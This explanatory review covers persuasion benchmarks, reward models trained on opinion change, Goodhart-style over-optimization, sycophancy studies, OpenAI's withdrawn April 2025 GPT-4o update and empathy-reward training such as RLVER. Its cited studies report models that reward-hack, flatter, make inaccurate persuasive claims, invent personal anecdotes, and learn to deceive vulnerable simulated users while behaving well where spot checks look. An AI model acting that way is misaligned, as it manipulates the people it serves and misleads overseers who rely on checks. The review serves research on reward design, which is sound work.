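| The model's task | Source of the score | Kind | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win support for a subjective claim | Target's stated support | Rational | 0.90 |
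| Justify choosing one of two arguments | LLM judge | Rational | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Target's stated intentions | Rational | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Model trained on human comparisons | Rational | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | LLM judge | Rational | 0.50 |
| Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | Whether the word appears unnoticed | Manipulative | 0.58 |
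| Con someone into donating money | Amount donated | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| Convince someone of a false fact | Target's answer to a question | Manipulative | −0.57 |
| Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | Other debaters' answers | Manipulative | Left out as unreliable |

Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation of 0.25 mentioned earlier covers the eight tests that gave reliable scores, and the highest correlation between any two of them was 0.73. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29, so the rankings differ mainly because the tests measure different things.

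The average correlation of 0.25 is uncertain, since a different choice of models could plausibly have given anything from 0 to 0.50. Most of the agreement comes from weak models, which rank near the bottom on nearly every test. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models small enough for the researchers to run themselves, but zero among the five large ones they accessed through the developers' services. Regulators and developers worry most about the persuasiveness of the largest models, whose ranking may depend largely on which test is used.

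Agreement between tests seems to depend more on the kind of task than on how a test scores it. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed with each other at 0.56 on average. The three reliable tests of manipulation agreed with each other at only 0.03, and with the rational tests at 0.06. But the 0.03 figure comes from only three pairs of tests, and Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation was no longer significant after correction for the number of groupings tried, so the pattern is plausible but needs more tests to confirm it.

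### Refusals and general capability

Refusals to manipulate are part of the explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every attempt to con someone out of money. The researchers counted a refusal as zero persuasion, which reflects how the model behaves in use but not how persuasive it would be if it tried. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

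That adjustment misses models that decline without saying so. When asked to write a paragraph supporting a false fact, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs. The researchers then counted only the paragraphs that supported the false fact. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced its target with 91% of these, against a median of 63% for all the models. This change also raised the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

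A model that would be very good at manipulation can still get a low score for it. The low score is reassuring about the model's current behaviour, but less so about how it would behave if someone later removed the safeguards.

General capability explains some of the remaining agreement. Controlling for it lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. The test of winning support for a subjective claim ranked models more like the capability score than like any other persuasion test, which is a problem for discriminant validity. Some correlation with capability is reasonable, since capability should help a model persuade, but at a correlation of 0.90 the test adds little information beyond the capability score.

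All of these figures also depend on one language model simulating the target. The researchers tried a different model in that role on two of the tests, and it reproduced the rankings fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But human targets might respond differently from both models.

### From ranking models to ranking replies

As with the judges of empathy, ranking models is a different task from ranking one model's replies to a prompt, which a reward has to do. Low agreement between tests on the first task doesn't imply low agreement on the second. Two tests could rank Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in opposite orders, yet both score a reply with a relevant statistic above the same reply without it. Or both could give a tiny model low scores for persuasiveness, but rank two good replies differently.

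Replies from one model all reflect the same general capability, so much of the agreement between the tests that comes from differences in capability would probably disappear. Refusals could become a larger cause of disagreement. Suppose a model refuses half of the requests to con someone, and its reward is the amount of money donated. It can raise its average reward simply by refusing less often. Its persuasion score would then rise because it had become more willing to manipulate people, even though it was no better at it.

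### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

A reward model can also learn from measured changes of opinion, without any ratings of persuasiveness. The largest test of this approach is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom stated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and everyone stated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions.

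Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between people who had such a conversation and a control group who didn't. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so participants weren't just being polite to the chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to serve as the reward model. It predicted how far the person's opinion would move, based on the conversation up to a given point. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. Unlike reinforcement learning, this selection leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, but it pushes the conversation towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

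They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They tried each method alone and both together on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B.

The two Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average without either method. Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.32 points. Imitating persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which was not significant, and combining the methods brought no significant extra benefit. The reward model raised the small Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

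Imitation may have failed for the same reason O'Keefe distrusts correlations between people. Many of the conversations with the largest changes of opinion were probably with people who were easy to persuade, so a model that imitates those conversations doesn't necessarily learn better arguments. The researchers tested the reward model more rigorously, by randomly assigning people to conversations with or without its selections, so the difference between the groups shows that its selections changed people's opinions.

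The gain was much smaller for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. On average the reward model added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, with no gain in the second experiment and a gain of 0.80 in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies. If all the drafts are about equally persuasive, even a perfect reward model can't add much by choosing among them.

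### The cost in accuracy

The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

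| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models select replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 405B receives instructions to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

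The reward model had a small effect on accuracy when choosing among only 12 drafts, adding about two inaccurate claims in every hundred. Accuracy fell further when several persuasive features were combined. The researchers used machine learning to find the combinations of model, instructions and training that persuaded people most. In those conversations, opinions moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and the models made 22.5 factual claims instead of 5.6. The share of inaccurate claims was 30%, compared with 16% on average. A person in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore have encountered about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

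The reward model predicted changes of opinion well enough that optimising for its scores changed people's opinions, so it had a better claim to validity than most scores for tone. It was still a harmful target to some degree, because it predicted only how far opinions would move and didn't penalise false claims. A more accurate reward model of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, and would select false claims more reliably if they helped to change opinions.

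It is less clear whether false claims help. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims, true or false. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than the seven other strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. They also reduced the share of claims rated accurate for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation may run out of solid ones and start using doubtful ones.

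The number of claims can't fully explain the reward model's success. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. It probably also selected for more relevant facts or better-timed arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that inaccurate claims could be either a cause or a by-product of greater persuasion, but they find some evidence that the claims are a by-product. Telling the large Llama model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. If inaccurate claims add nothing to persuasion, a reward that also penalised them might reduce persuasion only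 slightly, but the study didn't test one.

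## What happens when a model is trained to raise an imperfect score

Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among 12 or 20 drafts, and the Llama models' claims still became slightly less accurate. Reinforcement learning optimizes a score more strongly, often over thousands of steps, so over-optimization is a bigger danger. Over-optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

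### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants supportive replies and uses a score with two parts. One part measures how much a reply really supports the reader, and the other counts its tone markers, such as "I'm so sorry" or "that sounds really hard".

$$\text{score} = \text{support} + \text{markers}$$

Across the model's ordinary replies, the two parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for support and 3 for markers. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its correlation with support is 0.5. That would look respectable in a validation study, where defenders of persuasiveness ratings rely on a correlation of 0.41.

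Now suppose the developer keeps only replies that score 4 points above average, which is about what the best of 27 drafts achieves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of such a gain is real:

$$\text{expected support} = \frac{\text{variance of support}}{\text{variance of support}+\text{variance of markers}}\times\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+3}\times 4 = 1$$

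The score rises by 4 points, but support rises by only 1, and the other 3 points come from extra tone markers. The developer has overestimated the improvement by a factor of four.

The replies still became more supportive, and under these assumptions they always will. However hard the developer selects, a quarter of each gain in the score is real. Independent, normally distributed error makes progress slower than it looks, but the model can get worse only if one of the assumptions fails.

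### When markers crowd out substance

Support and markers stop being independent when they compete for space. Suppose a model writes at most eight sentences. Each sentence of useful help adds 1 point to both support and the score, while each sentence of sympathy adds 3 points to the score and none to support.

| Stage of training | Sentences of help | Sentences of sympathy | Score | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
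| Start | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 8 | 24 | 0 |

At first the model can raise its score by writing more of everything, so support doubles. Once its replies reach eight sentences, it can raise the score further only by replacing help with sympathy. Support then falls to zero while the score keeps rising. (In reality the first line of sympathy probably helps the reader, but the eighth probably doesn't.)

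A developer who checked this score before training might well have found it valid. Among short replies, the longer ones often contain both more sympathy and more help. The finding would have been correct for the replies checked, but training produced replies of a different kind.

Crowding out is easier to catch if it already happens in ordinary replies. In the first example, a correlation of −0.58 between support and markers would eliminate the benefit of selecting high-scoring replies. But it would also reduce the score's correlation with support to zero, and the developer would see that before training began.

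### Rare but enormous errors

Errors that almost never occur can also make a score fail. In the first example, suppose that one reply in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 100 points to the score because of a quirk in the scorer, without making the reply more supportive. The score's correlation with support falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, and a developer who tests the score on 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. But practically every reply that scores near 100 contains it, since an ordinary reply would have to be 50 standard deviations above average to score that high. Selecting the very highest scores therefore brings no extra support.

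*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result of training a model to raise an imperfect score depends on the kind of errors in the score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution, the model can reach an arbitrarily high score while remaining no better than it was before training. Pushing harder on the score keeps improving quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

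The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, works badly here. Developers normally measure that distance as KL divergence, which compares how probable each reply is before and after training. If the model learns to use the lucky phrase in 10% of its replies, its average score rises by 10 points at a distance of about 0.6. Getting the same 10 points by shifting towards better-scoring ordinary replies would take a distance of 12.5, so the useless strategy incurs a smaller penalty.

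Kwa and colleagues checked the scores of two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because they could observe only the scores, not the errors. They also think that real errors probably depend on quality. An LLM judge that grades tone from 1 to 10 can't award 100, so its scale rules out errors that large, but it doesn't prevent crowding out.

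### The over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a model is optimized more strongly for a high score. Collecting human judgements at every level of optimization would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized versions of GPT-3 for high scores from the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

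The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it later. When the system picks the best of $n$ drafts, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. The researchers proposed this formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

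Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The penalty on distance had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the small reward models scoring replies unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

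The study's models are old and small. Its gold standard was also a reward model, so the curves don't capture any gap between what human labellers choose and what people really want. That gap may be a larger problem for tone than the error the curves do measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimization also in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't fix it and may have made it worse. In rubric-based training, *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes research in which models learned to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers declined. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score much as the worked example does, as true quality plus bias plus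 noise. Its examples of bias include wordiness and sycophancy.

### Padding with emotion words

A small example of such a loophole comes from emotion recognition. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions of the person in it. The reward compared the model's list with one from human annotators and treated synonyms such as "glad" and "happy" as the same answer. Extra words therefore lowered the reward little, and each one was another chance to match the annotators. The model began to produce long lists of redundant emotion words.

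The researchers stopped this by reducing the reward for lists longer than the annotators' own. One version multiplied the reward by the length of the annotators' list divided by the length of the model's. A model that gave eight words when the annotators gave two would keep a quarter of its reward. The long lists disappeared, and performance fell only slightly, from 68.39 to 67.79. With a gentler penalty, it was 68.05. A stricter penalty also worked, but caused problems with the reward during training.

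An earlier version of the paper, *AffectGPT-R1* (2026), also tried using an AI model to judge which descriptions best fitted the video. Training on the judge's verdicts alone lowered performance from 62.52 to 59.93, while training on the comparison with human labels raised it to 63.35. Lian and colleagues suspect that the verdicts added noise because the judge was too poor at predicting human preferences.

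### Do preferences reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the early case that human preferences teach models to agree with users. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The effects were modest, with no feature changing a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

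They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing replies, because the corrections gave no explanation and each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

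Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the reply it scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

Human preferences now look less important as a cause of sycophancy than the 2023 paper suggested. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the behaviour seems to come from the text and example replies that models learn to imitate.

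*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement that the facts support from agreement that they don't. In three large collections of human preferences, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators for a project that set out to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

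A reward model can do harm even if it gives higher scores to agreement only some of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score 128 replies to each question in a set, of which 64 agreed with a user's mistake and 64 corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, training on the reward would encourage a model to agree with the mistake.

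### Style biases and a partial remedy

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested automated scorers for bias towards length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they compared the scorers' choices with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of replies. The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs.

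For sycophancy, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, the reward models about as often or slightly less, and the LLM judges about 75% to 85% of the time. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so current judges may do better. But a developer who replaced human annotators with one of these judges would have rewarded flattery much more. Persuasive phrasing can also sway LLM judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) raised the scores of incorrect mathematical solutions by adding remarks such as appeals to the judge's past decisions.

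Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases from the reward models with extra training examples. For each example, they exaggerated one of the five features in a reply that annotators had rejected, and used the altered version as the rejected reply. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points.

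For sycophancy, the extra training raised the reward models' disagreement with human choices from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection, because the reward models had chosen the flattering version less often than people did even before the training. By the study's criterion of agreement with people, the training made the reward models worse on sycophancy. But if the aim is for a chatbot to tell users the truth, people's choices are a doubtful criterion, and a reward model that chooses flattery less often than people do may be an improvement.

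### People prefer models that take their side

Participants in a 2026 *Science* study by Myra Cheng and colleagues preferred validating replies. This gives reason to doubt that people like the replies that serve them best, and therefore that human approval is a good training target. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers first collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used posts on which most human readers had answered yes, such as one from someone who had left rubbish in a park with no bins. Eleven leading models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases on average.

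The researchers then ran two kinds of experiment. In one, participants read about a conflict, imagined they were the person asking the model about it, and saw a reply from either a sycophantic model or one instructed to be critical but polite. In the other, they discussed a conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both, people who received sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or change their behaviour.

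The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may be one reason participants felt less need to make amends.

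It is harder to show that the sycophantic advice was worse in every case. For the Reddit posts, the forum's readers had already judged the poster to be at fault. But when participants discussed their own conflicts, no outsider could say who was wrong, and some who decided not to apologize may have been right. The ratings are a problem for training either way, because a developer who rewarded perceived quality, trust or return visits would have picked the sycophantic model.

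### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

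This can happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward, but 2 points higher on predicted thumbs-up. The flattering reply earns the higher total reward only if thumbs-up counts for more than half as much as the main reward. Changing that weight can therefore change which reply wins, even though both signals score the replies the same way as before.

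OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial and the new reward both depended on what users liked, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that a model pleased users too much.

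The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

The episode is good evidence that approval signals can distort a carefully tested product. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models, where placing a short, accurate profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7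 percentage points.

### Training on the reactions of an audience

Thumbs-up buttons record whether one user liked a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to maximize such feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback.

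Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Spot checks could easily miss this, because a tester who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The manipulation could also lower an average honesty score by at most 2% of its range.

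In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for customers, campaign messages for voters and social media posts for readers. The table gives the main results as percentage increases over the models' starting levels.

| Audience | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
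| Voters | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Readers | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The harms increased for all three audiences, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. In every row, the harm grew by a larger percentage than the gain. Comparing percentages can mislead, though. Disinformation nearly tripled in the posts for readers, but a rare behaviour can increase that much and still be uncommon.

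Both studies used language models to play the audience, and real people may react differently. A simulated customer can't look up a product or remember being cheated last time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, inaccurate claims didn't clearly make conversations more persuasive. The simulations are better evidence of what a model will learn from an easily fooled audience than of how easily people are fooled. They are still relevant to tone scores, because developers who reward a simulated user's reported feelings are training on that kind of audience.

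### Faults of particular rewards

A defender of tone scores can reply that these are all faults of particular rewards and don't show that scoring tone is itself a mistake. A thumbs-up records approval and was never meant to measure warmth. Participants in the *Science* study chose between agreement and criticism, and a warm reply can contain either. The emotion-recognition model had found a loophole, which a length penalty closed with almost no loss in performance. Even the *Nature* study of warmth trained its models to imitate examples that validated users as well as sounding warm.

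Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues tests this reply quite directly. They searched 3,602 values for those that tend to make an automated judge favour sycophantic responses, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a scoring rubric for each value and another for its opposite. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with each rubric as the reward.

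After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, and it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at about 6 points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

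These results support the reply in two ways. First, the effects were small, even though the researchers had deliberately looked for values that would cause trouble, and the effects varied with the value and how its rubric described it. Second, some rubrics had faults that a careful reader would have noticed. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", and a developer could delete that line.

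But nobody had asked for that line. The request to Claude Opus was for criteria that capture the value, and it didn't mention sycophancy. A developer who asks a model for a supportiveness rubric and doesn't check it could unknowingly train on the same fault. The effect might also be larger with a larger model or longer training.

Scoring tone doesn't have to produce sycophancy, but the repairs are harder than the reply suggests. The length penalty worked because annotators had already listed the right emotions, so the researchers could see both the padding and how little harm the penalty did. For flattery, the available standard was people's preferences, and people chose the flattering version half the time. Combining several reward models would help only with errors they don't share. Gao and colleagues could see their curve turn downwards because they had a gold score for comparison. A developer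 who trains on a warmth score can make a similar comparison by regularly asking new readers to rate the model's warmth. No such check exists for sincerity, which depends on the speaker's state, so a sincerity score could keep rising without anyone knowing whether the model had become more sincere.

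## Models trained on empathy rewards

Williams and Carroll, and El and Zou, trained models on simulated audiences to find out what could go wrong. Other researchers have done so to make chatbots more empathetic. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to leave a simulated user in a better mood.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

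The simulated user is a language model, DeepSeek-V3, playing a character. Before training, a language model writes a persona for each character (age, job, hobbies, way of speaking) and a troubling event for the character to talk about. The character also has an intention it must not state openly, and rules for which kinds of reply raise or lower its mood.

After each reply from the chatbot, DeepSeek-V3 answers a fixed set of questions about what the reply was meant to express, whether this fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message to match the new mood. The character says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and leaves if it falls very low. The reward for the whole conversation is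 the final score divided by 100.

Suppose the character has quarrelled with her flatmate about an unpaid bill, and her hidden intention is to hear that it wasn't her fault. Her score starts at 50. If the chatbot says that the flatmate overreacted, the score might rise to 58, and if it asks whether she could have paid sooner, the score might fall to 44. A conversation full of sympathetic replies might end at 85, for a reward of 0.85, whether or not she was at fault.

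In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character has this intention. A model that agreed with everyone would still do badly, because in another 132 scenarios the character wants a critical analysis of the problem or help with self-reflection. In the rest, characters want things like a listener, praise or practical advice. So the reward teaches the model to work out what a user wants to hear and say it. This helps a user who wants honest criticism but harms one who wants a false excuse.

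### From 13.3 to 79.2

Wang and colleagues tested the model on the Sentient Benchmark, a set of 100 new scenarios of the same kind. The average final emotion score rose from 13.3 before training to 79.2 for the best version afterwards. The share of conversations that reached 100 rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Scores for mathematics, programming and following instructions changed by less than two points each.

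DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, with the same eight hidden intentions. Testing on new scenarios shows that the model hadn't simply memorised conversations, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned to comfort people or to get favourable responses from DeepSeek-V3.

Two other results in the paper suggest that part of the gain is specific to the training setup. When the simulated user wanted casual conversation instead of support, the score rose only from 37.8 to 62.1. GPT-4o scored about 80 on both tests, so the trained model matched it on support conversations, which it had trained on, but was 19 points behind on casual ones. The researchers also built a more reserved simulated user, whose mood improved only if a reply addressed the hidden intention. With this user, the best model's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained with the reserved user from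 the start did worse with both users, scoring 44.7 with the reserved one and 66.4 with the ordinary one. According to the paper, a very demanding user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

During training, the model praised users more and used what the paper calls "deep empathy" about eight times as often, which the paper presents as a sign of authentic empathy. But that category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life. The instructions for classifying replies give the example of a supporter who remembers crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. A chatbot has no such memory, so a story like this would be false, but it could still raise both the emotion score and the count of empathetic replies.

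### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. "Verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code to see whether it works.

There is no reference answer for how a reply made someone feel. Anyone with the records can verify that DeepSeek-V3 gave a conversation a score of 85 and that its stated reasons fit the character's rules. Wang and colleagues also call the scores deterministic, because the simulator derives each one through set reasoning steps. Getting the same score every time would make the score reliable, but it would not show that the score is a valid measure of how someone felt.

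The paper argues that these scores avoid the opacity of a learned reward model and so help to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's faults. The written reasons make mistakes easier for a person to find, but DeepSeek-V3 learned its judgements from data, as a reward model does, and can have similar blind spots. The researchers checked whether the chatbot was raising its score by writing longer replies and found that it mostly wasn't. Padding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains, but this check does not rule out flattery.

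### Who completed the questionnaire

The RLVER paper argues that the emotion score is psychologically realistic, citing earlier work by much the same team. That work, *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), introduced the simulator and reported that its scores correlate at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a relationship, often one between a counsellor and a client. One of the questionnaire's four parts covers how honest, direct and sincere the helper is.

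DeepSeek-V3, rather than human users, completed the questionnaire, based on the inner thoughts that the simulated user had written during its conversations with the chatbots. By default, the simulated user was also DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote a character's thoughts and gave the character a mood score, then read the thoughts and rated the relationship. If the thoughts included "finally, someone who understands me", both scores would naturally be high. The correlation shows that DeepSeek-V3's scores are consistent with each other. Campbell and Fiske would count this as closer to reliability than to validity, since the two methods are almost as similar as possible. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and deep the conversations were, but DeepSeek-V3 produced those ratings too.

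Some of the paper's other evidence is better. When the researchers used four different language models as the simulated user, the rankings of ten chatbots had correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model plays the user. They also gave four people 100 conversation excerpts, with the same background information the simulator had, and asked whether the user's mood should go up or down. The annotators agreed with the simulator 85% of the time on average, and with each other 79% of the time.

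This shows that the simulator's characters react roughly as readers expect. But the annotators judged only the direction of the change, while the reward depends on its size. They also predicted a fictional character's mood from a description rather than reporting their own.

### What later rewards tried to fix

Three later projects each aimed to correct a particular fault in earlier rewards. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises Tencent's simulator because one agent both holds the conversation and scores it. In its own evaluation, the model that plays the user doesn't know the scoring criteria, and a separate model gives the scores.

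One research team wanted to train a chatbot to give replies that were both empathetic and humanlike. The team first used leading language models to judge whether a person had written each reply, and used these verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange. When the team tested such judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified only 42% to 51% of replies correctly.

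The Echo-N1 team then trained two judges, one that was given only the reply and one that was also given the preceding conversation. The reply-only judge was slightly more accurate on the ordinary test (91% against 89%) and much more accurate on a set of deceptive examples (91% against 31%). But it was the worse reward, because the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. The team therefore used the other judge, despite its lower accuracy.

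The empathy reward came from another trained judge. It inferred from the conversation what kind of support the user wanted, then compared the chatbot's reply with a middling reply written by Gemini. The chatbot received a reward only if the judge rated its reply higher.

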